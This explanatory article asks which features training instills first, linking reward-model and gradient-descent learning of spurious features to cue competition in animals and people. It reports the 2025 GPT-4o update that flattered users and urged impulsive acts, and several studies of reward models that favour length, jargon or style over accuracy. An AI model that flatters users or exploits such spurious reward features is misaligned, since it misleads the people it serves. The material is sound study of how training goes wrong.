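# Predicting which values and behaviors training instills first

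## The question and the training methods it concerns

Training data for an artificial intelligence (AI) model usually fits several patterns at once. For example, people who rate a chatbot's answers may prefer accurate ones, but accurate answers also tend to be long or polite, and a model can earn better ratings by learning any of these properties. The property that the designers want the model to act on is called the intended feature, and a property that merely occurs alongside it in the training data is called a spurious feature. Researchers want to predict, before training starts, which of the two a model will learn first and which will govern its behavior afterwards. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in animals and people, called cue competition.

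A 2025 ChatGPT update shows why the problem matters. On April 25, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version had done well in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

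This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own product, and the company called it an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published the week it withdrew the update, more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI reported no training run without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much that signal contributed to the outcome. The suggested mechanism is that a thumbs-up can mean an answer was correct or that it was pleasant to read, so a score built from thumbs-ups rises with either. GPT-4o has since been retired from ChatGPT, on a date OpenAI (2026) set as February 13, 2026.

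### How training changes a model

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A feature, which psychologists would call a cue, is any property of the input that could help predict the right output, such as the number of words in a text, the presence of a bulleted list, or the truth of a claim.

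Gradient descent is the procedure that sets a network's parameters. It runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce that error. It then adjusts all the parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with fresh examples thousands or millions of times. The designers' intentions affect this process only through the examples and the way error is measured. If counting words reduces the error, training will tend to produce a mechanism that counts words.

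Language models first go through pretraining, in which gradient descent trains them to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these stages in order, beginning with supervised fine-tuning on instructions. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with ideal answers, written by people or by existing models, and adjusts the language model to make each successive word of the ideal answer more probable. The model copies whatever is regular in those answers, from their facts to their punctuation, because the training data includes no bad answers for contrast.

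A reward model is a separate network trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a rater preferred. It learns to score answers so that the preferred one scores higher than the rejected one. Training the reward model does not change the assistant.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A developer may combine several scores. OpenAI's include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

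The behaviors this step amplifies depend on what the model already does. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved for an idealized version of the step that a behavior becomes more common exactly when it is associated with high reward among the answers the starting model would write. When the optimization is weak, the condition for sycophancy to increase is that answers endorsing a user's false belief score higher on average than answers correcting it. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, there is little sycophancy to amplify.

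Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers. It trains the assistant directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes this as using differences in the model's own likelihoods as the reward.

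Reward models and DPO learn from comparisons between two answers, which largely cancel whatever the answers have in common. If every answer in a dataset is polite, these methods get almost nothing from the politeness, while supervised fine-tuning on the same answers would teach the model to be polite.

### Why the data leave the behavior open

Suppose a company wants an honest assistant and collects 1,000 comparisons between two answers. In each comparison, one answer is honest and the other contains a falsehood, and raters choose the honest answer 950 times. The honest answer is usually also longer, because true explanations need qualifications, and better formatted, because careful writers use lists and headings. It usually agrees with the user more, because most users who state an opinion in this dataset happen to be right.

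In 800 of the pairs, the honest answer is also the longer one, so a reward model that counts words scores the same answer higher as one that checks facts. Only the other 200 pairs separate honesty from length, and even those are noisy, since raters chose the long falsehood in 25 of them. If the company had collected only pairs in which the honest answer was longer, a million more of them would not have helped. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the dataset, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

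The format of the data is partly responsible. A comparison records that one answer is better, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that this reduces a judgment with many dimensions to a single choice, without recording which quality decided the choice. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the resulting mistake as causal misidentification, in which the reward model attributes the preference to something that did not cause it.

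Real preference data has the same structure, though less neatly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one was heavy with jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, and compared the preferences of four reward models trained on the dataset with new human judgments. On formatting, the models differed from the human majority in only about 15% of cases, so their preference for lists mostly matched people's. On jargon, they differed in more than half, and favored it far more often than people did. A slight preference for jargon in the data accompanied a strong one in the models, which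 suggests that the size of a correlation is a poor guide to how much weight a feature will get.

Designers don't necessarily know which features affect a reward model's scores. *One Bias After Another*, a March 2026 study of reward models, found correlations between their scores and how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model showed correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some of the ten styles tested.

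### What "first" can mean

A claim that a model learns one feature "first" may concern time, reliance or persistence, and these can come apart.

The plainest meaning of "first" is that a feature begins to affect the model's outputs earlier in training than its rivals do. Measuring this requires saved copies of the model from many points in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does this for questions that ask a language model to choose between two entities. At each saved copy, a simple statistical model predicts the language model's choices from how frequent the entities are, the order in which the prompt mentions them, and their true values. Only the true values point to the right answer, and the two shortcuts, frequency and order, were expected to dominate earlier.

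A model relies on the feature that decides its behavior when features disagree, regardless of the order in which it learned them. In the honesty example, the test is a pair with a short true answer and a long false one. A reward model might favor length for the first few hundred steps and still end up choosing the short true answer, which would mean it relies on honesty even though it learned to favor length first.

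A feature can also be hardest to change, meaning that its influence survives later training meant to remove or replace it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one colored shape in a maze and then another, and the agents still valued features of the first shape after the second stage. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that substantial early training on one useful kind of data can make language models worse at fitting another kind later. This effect was stronger in smaller models, so results on persistence from small networks may overstate the problem for large ones.

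Persistence in deployed products is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied it only under the prompt for that personality, yet the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause, used the words even more often. Many examples containing them had entered its fine-tuning data. The habit may therefore have persisted because a new model learned it from old outputs, rather than because one network retained it.

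### Signal strength and the hypothesis

A signal in the data can be strong in at least three ways, so the natural guess that the strongest signal is learned first is ambiguous. Predictivity is how often a feature agrees with the correct label or the rewarded response. Frequency is how often the feature is there to be learned from, which for comparisons means how often the two answers differ on it. Ease of detection is how easily the learner can pick out the feature. In the honesty example, whose numbers are all invented, each feature has a different combination of the three.

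| Feature | Pairs that differ on it | Raters chose the answer with more of it | What detecting it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1,000 | 95% | Knowing the facts |
| Length | 1,000 | 80% | Counting words |
| Formatting | 400 | 65% | Spotting list marks and headings |
| Agreement with the user | 300 | 80% | Comparing the answer with the user's stated view |

Honesty is the most predictive of the four and as frequent as length, but it is also the hardest to detect. We would predict that training instills honesty first if we considered only the label counts, but length or formatting first if we gave priority to ease of detection.

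How often a behavior appears in the training data can by itself affect whether a model learns it. Bhalla and colleagues found that behaviors tied to a narrow group of prompts, often about 0.1% of a preference dataset, may not noticeably change the trained model. When they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the prompts, at both the fine-tuning and DPO stages, the model acquired them. These results don't establish a threshold frequency, because the planted examples also differed in being designed to display the trait.

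Ease of detection is hard to measure because it depends on the learner as well as the data. A network that starts from random parameters cannot tell whether a statement is true, while a pretrained language model may already represent this. Researchers therefore measure ease of detection by the size or contrast of a feature in the input, by how well a simple classifier can read the feature from a model's internal representation, or by how far apart the model represents preferred and rejected examples.

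The hypothesis is that a network first learns the most easily detected adequate predictor, which then hinders learning of the others. A feature is "adequate" if it accounts for most of the training examples by itself. In the honesty example, length is adequate but formatting is not, because it gives no prediction for 600 of the 1,000 pairs. Learning length may hinder learning honesty because gradient descent learns from errors, and once the network has used length to eliminate most of them, little remains to push it toward honesty. Psychologists know similar effects as overshadowing, in which a salient cue weakens learning about another cue presented with it, and blocking, in which a cue learned earlier has this effect. Alcala, Prados and Urcelay (2023) describe how cues that predict the same outcome compete and end up weaker than they would alone.

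The hypothesis would be weaker if the order of learning followed predictivity or frequency and stayed the same when an experimenter made one feature easier or harder to detect. It would also be weaker if the model learned the easy feature first but this didn't slow its learning of the other. To test for slowing, one could train a second reward model on the same honesty pairs with the lengths equalized. If it learned honesty no faster than the original did, length had not slowed the original down. If a model learned length first but ended up relying on honesty, the claim about order would still hold, but there would be much less reason to worry about it.

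All of these tests need a measure of how easy something is to detect that does not come from the training run, because if "easily detected" just means "learned early", the hypothesis is true by definition.

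## Competition between cues in animal and human learning

Psychologists can measure how easily an animal learns about a cue before making it compete with another. They train separate groups of animals on each cue alone and compare how many trials each group needs to learn. This gives the independent measure of ease that the hypothesis requires.

Most early experiments used Pavlovian conditioning, in which an experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral cue, such as a light, just before an outcome that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. The animal begins to respond to the cue, and the strength of its response shows how strongly it has learned to expect the outcome.

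### The founding experiments

Ivan Pavlov reported overshadowing in 1927. He trained dogs with two cues at once, one much more intense than the other. The dogs then did not respond to the weaker cue by itself, although dogs could learn about that cue when it was trained alone. Kamin (1967) noted in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* that, in at least some of the studies, the dogs had already learned about the stronger cue in earlier experiments, which could have caused the effect.

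Kamin used rats to test the effect of a head start. The rats pressed a bar for food, and four times a day a three-minute cue ended with a brief shock. Rats press less when they expect a shock, so Kamin divided the presses during the cue by the total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

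One group of rats had eight trials with a light and a noise together. When Kamin then tested the light alone, their median ratio was 0.05, so they had learned about it very well. Another group had 16 trials with the noise alone before the same eight joint trials. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, close to the 0.44 of rats that had never experienced the light with a shock. This effect is called blocking. It also occurred when Kamin swapped the light and the noise, and many more joint trials did not reduce it. Blocking was only partial if he ended the first stage before the rats had fully learned about the first cue.

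The blocked rats had noticed the light. When it first joined the noise, the median suppression ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, before the light had been paired with any shock. Kamin concluded that an outcome has to be surprising for an animal to learn from it. When he quadrupled the shock as he added the light, the rats did learn about the light (ratio 0.14). Rats that had received the stronger shock from the beginning still showed blocking.

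Kamin then looked for overshadowing in rats that had not been trained on either cue beforehand. After eight trials with a light and a quiet noise together, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Rats learned more about a louder noise, with a ratio of 0.25 after 16 trials. Among rats trained on only one cue, those given the light had fully learned about it by the fifth trial, before the quiet noise had much effect on the others. Kamin suggested that overshadowing is a kind of blocking, in which the animal learns about the stronger cue first, which stops it from learning about the weaker one.

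Kamin repeated the experiment with a shock strong enough to make rats learn quickly about any cue, to check that overshadowing depended on the difference in learning speed and not the difference in intensity. The light was still much more intense than the quiet noise, but overshadowing disappeared. This is good evidence that the predictor learned first hinders learning about the others, and Kamin could have forecast the result from the single-cue groups.

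In 1976, Nicholas Mackintosh studied how the relative salience of cues affects learning. Alcalá and colleagues write that he found that when two cues are presented together, such as a loud tone and a mild noise, the more salient one gains more control over behavior. Two equally salient cues gain similar control, which reduces overshadowing to some extent.

How much an animal learns about a cue also depends on how well other cues predict the outcome. Allan Wagner and colleagues showed this in 1968, using a design described in *Overshadowing, but not relative validity, between the elements of an outcome* (Quigley and Haselgrove, 2023). A cue X always appeared with either A or B. In one condition, the outcome always followed A with X and never followed B with X. In the other, it followed each pair half the time. X therefore preceded the outcome on half of its trials in both conditions, but animals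 learned less about X in the first, where A was a better predictor. This effect, called relative validity, appeared in rats and rabbits, and later researchers found it in pigeons and in people's judgments about causes. How often a cue coincides with the outcome is therefore not enough to predict how much an animal will learn about it.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation based on surprise that covers all three effects. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a description of software for simulating conditioning, call it the baseline for other models. Machine-learning researchers use an update of the same form. The rule is:

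ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

- V_i is the associative strength of cue i, meaning how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔV_i is the change in that strength on one trial.
- α_i is the salience of cue i.
- β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, for instance on how intense a shock is.
- λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support. It is zero on trials without the outcome.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

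The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what all the cues together predicted. Cues compete under the Rescorla-Wagner rule because they share this error. Earlier models gave each cue its own error, so one cue could not affect learning about another.

Suppose A is four times as salient as B, with α_A = 0.4 and α_B = 0.1, and β and λ are both 1. Both cues start with zero associative strength.

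| Trial | Error on joint trial | V_A, trained jointly | V_B, trained jointly | V_B, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

On the first trial, B gains as much as it would have gained alone. From the second trial on, it gains less than it would have alone because A has already removed much of the error. A gains four times as much as B on every trial, so out of a total strength of 1, A approaches 0.8 and B can't exceed 0.2, however long training continues. If the cues were equally salient, each would reach 0.5 under this rule, which is much higher than 0.2 for B but still half of what it would reach alone.

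To model blocking, suppose A has already reached 1 when B first appears. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so B gains 0.1 × 1 × 0 = 0 on this and every later trial. After only three trials alone, A would have reached 0.784. B could then gain a fifth of the remaining 0.216, or about 0.04, which corresponds to Kamin's partial blocking. A higher λ can represent a stronger shock. Raising λ to 2 brings the error back to 1, and B starts to gain strength.

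A large enough head start outweighs salience. If B had reached 1 first, A would gain nothing despite being four times as salient. Kamin found that a weak cue could at least partially block an intense one. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* describes an imaginary squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree, in a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel learns little about it, even though it is more salient than the shape. A forecast based only on how easily each feature is detected would get this case wrong.

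To predict relative validity, the rule must also assume that β is larger when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't. If β is the same in both cases and all three cues are equally salient, X's strength settles around 1/3 in both of Wagner's conditions, so the rule predicts no difference. If β is twice as large when the outcome occurs, X's strength still settles at 1/3 where A is the better predictor, but averages about 4/9 where A and B predict the outcome equally well. Fixman and colleagues' software allows two values of β for this reason.

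### Whether the animal learned about the weaker cue

An animal that barely responds to cue B may have learned little about it, or may have learned about it without showing this in the test. The main theories disagree about which is true.

| Theory | Why the response to B is weak | What the animal learned about B |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | A already predicts the outcome | A limited amount if overshadowed, nothing if fully blocked |
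| Mackintosh | Attention moves to the better predictor | Some at first, then less and less |
| Pearce and Hall | Attention falls once the outcome is predictable | Some at first, then almost nothing |
| Configural | B alone differs from the pair the animal was trained on | The pair, with no separate association for B |
| Comparator | The animal compares B with A during the test | As much as if B had been trained alone |

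Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two types of theory. In one, an outcome produces less learning once it is predicted. In the other, the cue itself becomes harder to learn about. Rescorla and Wagner's theory is of the first type and keeps each cue's salience fixed. In the attention theories, salience changes with experience. Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend more to the best available predictors, while Pearce and Hall proposed that they attend more to cues whose consequences are uncertain. Mackintosh's theory therefore predicts faster new learning about a cue that has been reliable, and Pearce and Hall's predicts slower learning. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support both, and some newer models combine them.

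A more sensitive version of Kamin's blocking experiment gives some support to the attention theories. After the usual training, Kamin gave the rats four trials in which a shock followed the light alone. They learned faster than rats that were new to the light, with median ratios of 0.28 and 0.38, so blocking had not been quite total. A third group, which had received the light and noise together once instead of eight times, also scored 0.28. The rats had apparently learned a little on the first joint trial and nothing on the next seven. Attention theories can explain this if attention to the light was still high on the first trial. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain it only if the shock was still somewhat surprising on that trial. Kamin thought it was, because adding the light had briefly weakened the rats' response.

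Configural theories, such as the one John Pearce developed in 1987 and 1994, hold that an animal forms a single association between the whole pattern of cues and the outcome. The animal responds to B alone only to the extent that B resembles the pair. If the two cues are equally salient, the response to B should be half as strong as the response to the pair by Pearce's measure of similarity. Kamin had considered an older theory of this kind and thought it failed to explain the training results. Rats learned faster from the light and the loud noise together than from either alone, but adding the quiet noise to the light did not speed up learning. If the rats had been learning about the quiet noise and merely failed to recognize it later, adding it should have sped up learning too.

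According to the comparator hypothesis, the animal has learned about B but responds to it weakly because A is a better predictor. If so, repeatedly presenting A without the outcome, a procedure called extinction, should strengthen the response to B. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no effect on B, because B is absent during extinction and only cues that are present can change in strength.

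In *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound* (Matzel, Shuster and Miller, 1987), rats heard a tone that ended with a shock, and a light was on during the second half of the tone. The tone overshadowed the light, but the rats responded more to the light after extinction of the tone. This suggests overshadowing can hide learning. In Kamin's blocking experiments, however, extinction of the first cue after the joint trials did not remove blocking. A 1994 revision of the Rescorla-Wagner rule also allows an absent cue to gain strength when its former partner loses it. On that account, the rats in the 1987 study could have learned more about the light during extinction instead of revealing what they already knew.

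This disagreement matters for predicting which features a learner will rely on. If a learner has acquired the intended feature but does not use it, weakening the spurious feature might be enough to change its behavior. If it never acquired the intended feature, it would also need new training in which that feature helps reduce error.

### When competition fails to appear

Researchers have found blocking in honeybees, goldfish, rats and people. In *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, crickets that had learned to associate a visual pattern with a reward did not develop a significant preference for an odor later presented with the pattern, while crickets without this earlier training did.

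The effect is less dependable than this range of species suggests. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, reported 15 rodent experiments that all failed to produce it. A critic replied that current theories predict little or no blocking when both cues are of the same type, such as two sounds. According to *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, by Maes's group, 10 of the 15 experiments used such cues, so this objection doesn't explain the other five failures. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, suggested other possible causes, including the salience of the cues, repeated test trials and reliance on a single type of control group. The failures show that researchers can't yet reliably predict when blocking will happen, but not that Kamin's result was false.

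Overshadowing also depends on the details of training. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list experiments in which it was weaker when trials were close together (massed training), training went on longer, the cues lasted longer, or the cues predicted the outcome less reliably. The effect of longer training is a particular problem for the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because under that rule B in the worked example stays at 0.2 however long training continues. The rule also has no term for the time between trials.

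Animals sometimes learn more about a cue when it appears with a more salient one. Alcalá and colleagues cite examples from studies of taste aversion, fear and spatial learning. Researchers have had difficulty using theories of learning to predict whether two cues will compete or strengthen learning about each other.

### Cue competition in people

Experiments with people often use an imaginary patient with allergies. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes the usual blocking design. Participants first learn that food A causes a reaction. They then see that the patient also reacts after eating A and B together, and after eating two new foods, C and D, together. People often rate B as a less likely cause than C or D, although all three have preceded the reaction equally often.

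Blocking can be weak or absent. In the first experiment of *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, 200 people gave blocked foods an average allergy estimate of 0.55 and comparison foods 0.61, a standardized difference of 0.15. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports no blocking among healthy adults navigating a virtual maze by landmarks. All the landmarks were visual, so this may be another case in which similar cues did not compete.

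The evidence is mixed on whether a salient cue resists blocking. Alcalá and colleagues cite studies in animals and people in which making the added cue more salient reduced blocking. But they also cite a 2014 allergy experiment in which participants showed more blocking for striking foods, such as snake, than for ordinary ones, such as cucumber. The striking foods received higher ratings when they appeared alone, so the salience manipulation had worked. How readily people learn about a feature by itself may therefore not predict how readily they learn about it when it appears with an established cue.

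Alcalá and colleagues ran experiments with colors and Chinese characters on people who did not know Chinese. They expected the colors to be easier to learn about. Showing the cues for one, three or nine seconds generally made little difference to overshadowing, except that people who had very little time learned mainly about the color. In a second experiment, participants first did a task in which either colors or symbols were useful. Cues from the useful category were then less prone to overshadowing, even though the specific colors and symbols were new. This agrees with Mackintosh's view that salience depends partly on what has been useful before. A forecast would therefore need to consider the learner's history as well as the new data.

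Blocking also depends on how people process a pair of cues. In a 1994 study that Alcalá and colleagues describe, people showed blocking only after training that encouraged them to treat the cues separately. Those who treated each combination as a whole did not show it, which is what a configural theory would predict.

Outcomes, like cues, may compete with each other. Quigley and Haselgrove showed 32 people foods that caused either one allergic reaction or two. People learned less about the link between a food and a reaction when the food also caused another reaction. But the same researchers found no relative validity effect between outcomes, so outcomes that compete in one way may not compete in another.

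### Learning what people are like

Learning that something is good or healthy may work differently from learning that it predicts a shock. Two online experiments tested this using attribute conditioning, in which people come to see a neutral person or object as having a quality of something that appears alongside it. Participants, mostly university students, saw cartoon people paired with either an apple or a donut. They later rated each person from 0 to 10 on several qualities, including health.

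The first experiment tested blocking in 245 participants. One cartoon person appeared with the apple eight times, and then that person and a second person appeared together with the apple four times. Two new people also appeared together with the apple four times. If blocking had occurred, the second person would have seemed less healthy than the two new people, because the first person already predicted the apple. The experiment used the same design with the donut.

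Participants learned from the pairings. They rated people who had appeared with the apple as healthier than people who had appeared with the donut, and also as more athletic, educated and organized, though less humorous. But there was no blocking. In the apple condition, the person expected to be blocked received slightly higher health ratings than the comparison person. The data were at least 30 times more likely if there was no blocking than if there was.

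The second experiment, with 213 participants, tested overshadowing. Cartoon people appeared with a food eight times each, some alone and others in pairs. Participants learned about as much about the people shown in pairs as about those shown alone. The data were about nine times more likely if there was no overshadowing than if there was. Earlier studies of how people come to like or dislike things had also failed to find cue competition.

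One explanation is that seeing a person next to an apple may make that person bring health to mind, without the viewer learning to predict anything. If learning depends only on how often two things occur together, a second person in the picture does not reduce learning about the first. Another possibility is that people reason about what they see. Someone who believes that the first person predicts the apple does not need the second to predict it, but someone who believes only that both people appeared with an apple can associate both with health.

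Other features of the experiments could have prevented competition. Participants only watched the pictures and never had to predict the food, so they got no feedback on wrong predictions. The cues were all cartoon people, and none was much more noticeable than the others. They also appeared for only a second before the food, and an earlier study found blocking with cues that lasted six seconds but the reverse with cues that lasted three. A better test would have people predict the quality and learn from their mistakes, with one cue much more noticeable than the other. If competition then appeared, its absence here would have come from how people were learning rather than from their learning an evaluation.

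## How far gradient descent follows the same rule

For the simplest kind of network, gradient descent is the Rescorla-Wagner rule in different notation. The engineers Widrow and Hoff published the same update in 1960, twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner proposed theirs for animals. Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, call the two nearly identical, a match they first pointed out in 1981. Gradient descent behaves differently in deeper networks and with other measures of error, so findings about rats don't carry over directly to modern models.

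### The shared equation

A linear model multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, so its output is ŷ = Σ w_i x_i. If the correct label is y, half the squared error is ½(y − ŷ)². Gradient descent on this quantity, with a learning rate η, changes each weight by:

Δw_i = η x_i (y − ŷ)

This is the Widrow-Hoff rule. The contribution of cue i to the output is V_i = w_i x_i. Multiplying both sides by x_i gives the change in that contribution:

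ΔV_i = η x_i² (y − ΣV)

This equation matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule if the learning rate η corresponds to β, the squared input x_i² to the salience α_i, and the label y to λ, the strength that the outcome can support. Doubling the size of an input therefore makes the cue four times as salient. A linear model with inputs of 2 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 would reproduce the earlier table of joint training, in which cue A was four times as salient as cue B.

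Milin, Tucker and Divjak (2020) explain in *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* that the match depends on the cues sharing an error. In a linear model they must share one, because the model makes a single prediction from all its inputs.

The correspondence has some gaps. The Rescorla-Wagner rule needs two values of β for relative validity, but ordinary gradient descent has one learning rate, so a designer would have to give the positive examples extra weight to match them. Neither equation has a term for timing within a trial, although Sutton and Barto note that the interval between cue and outcome strongly affects conditioning. Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, showed that a perceptron, an early one-layer network, is formally equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner model but can predict different results for some experiments, because the two differ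 as algorithms.

### A large cue against a reliable one

In the earlier overshadowing example, both cues always preceded the outcome. Designers more often face a spurious feature that is easy to detect but sometimes wrong, and an intended feature that is harder to detect but more reliable.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 equally often. Cue A is +2 or −2, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples. Cue B is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign always matches the label. A is 16 times as salient as B, because 2² is 4 and 0.5² is 0.25.

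Let a and b be the contributions of the two cues to the output when each points toward +1. Both start at zero, and the ideal output has size 1. If the learning rate is small, averaging the update over all the examples gives:

da/dt = 4(0.8 − a − 0.8b)

db/dt = 0.25(1 − 0.8a − b)

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The numbers outside the brackets are the saliences. The 0.8 is the correlation between A and the label (0.9 − 0.1), and also between A and B. Each bracket contains what remains for that cue to explain.

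| Time | A's contribution | B's contribution | B's contribution if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 6.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Trained alone, A would rise to 0.8. With B present, it quickly peaks at 0.71, around t = 1. A's early rise removes most of the error that B could have reduced, so B approaches its final value with a time constant of 11 to 12, compared with 4 if trained alone. As B grows, it accounts for the label in the examples where A is right, and the examples where A is wrong push A back down. B overtakes A at about t = 6.4 and eventually replaces it.

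When the cues disagree, the larger contribution decides the sign of the output. The model therefore gets every such example wrong until B overtakes A at t = 6.4, and its accuracy stays at 90%. After that, it gets them all right. A model stopped at t = 5 would rely on the spurious feature, while one trained to t = 10 would rely on the intended feature, despite having learned the spurious one first.

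Both parts of the hypothesis hold here, but only temporarily. The network learns the easily detected cue first, which slows its learning of the other. The delay depends heavily on how often the data separate the two cues. If A matched the label 99% of the time, the time constant for B would be a little over 100. If A always matched, no example would favor B over A, and the contributions would settle at 0.94 and 0.06. This is the permanent overshadowing that the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts for two cues that always occur together.

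Likewise, if the model had learned A before B appeared, it would still end up relying on B, because 10% of the examples contradict A. Kamin's blocked rats had no such examples, since the shock followed both cues on every joint trial.

The intended feature is rarely as clean as B. Suppose random noise half as large as the cue blurs B, so that B still has the right sign about 98% of the time. The contributions that minimize the squared error are then 0.33 for A and 0.59 for B. Longer training would not remove the model's dependence on A, because A helps correct for the noise in B.

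These results also assume plain gradient descent. Many networks are trained with Adam, a variant that scales each weight's steps according to the size of its recent gradients. In the example, gradient descent initially increases A's contribution 12.8 times as fast as B's. Adam would initially move both weights at roughly the same speed, which would lower the ratio to about 4. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam is more resistant to simplicity bias than standard gradient descent, so the calculation may exaggerate A's advantage in networks trained with Adam.

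### Deeper networks learn in steps

Adding a second layer of weights to a linear model doesn't let it compute anything new, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one. But it does change how the model learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how learning proceeds in linear networks with a hidden layer.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) divides the relationship between inputs and outputs into modes. A mode links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together in the training data. In the paper's example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.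 The animal-plant mode is stronger because it explains more of the training set.

Let u be the strength that the network has learned for a mode so far, and τ a constant that sets the time scale. In a network with one layer of weights, u follows τ du/dt = s − u. In a network with two layers that start out with small, equal weights, it follows:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The extra u comes from the second layer. Each layer's weights affect the output only through the other layer, so when both layers' weights are tiny, both gradients are small. As a result, u grows slowly at first, then faster as the layers strengthen each other, and levels off near s. The time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s.

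For example, suppose two modes have strengths 2 and 1, with τ = 1 and u starting at 0.001. A one-layer network reaches half of each mode's strength at t = 0.69. A two-layer network reaches half of the stronger mode's strength at t = 1.9, when it has learned only 4% of the weaker mode, and half of the weaker mode's strength at t = 3.5. This staggered learning produces a series of plateaus and sudden improvements.

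When all the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, a one-layer network learns every mode at the same rate, and a mode's correlation with the output determines only the final weights. In the deeper network, that correlation also determines how soon the network learns the mode. A mode's strength grows when a pattern is more frequent, more predictive or larger, so it combines several quantities that a forecaster might want to separate.

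This result supports the claim about order but not the claim that early learning hinders later learning. Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs and special starting weights, under which the modes develop independently. The weaker mode is learned later because it is weak, and removing the stronger one would not speed it up. One exception is a network whose hidden layer is too narrow to hold every mode. It ends up with only the strongest modes that fit and never learns the rest.

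The order seems to hold when some of the assumptions are relaxed. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues found that their formula roughly matched simulations that started from small random weights, including simulations of a nonlinear network. They warned that the nonlinear match probably depends on the problem. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) tested training on a random sample of the data at each step instead of the whole dataset. The network still learned in stages, but took longer to learn each mode.

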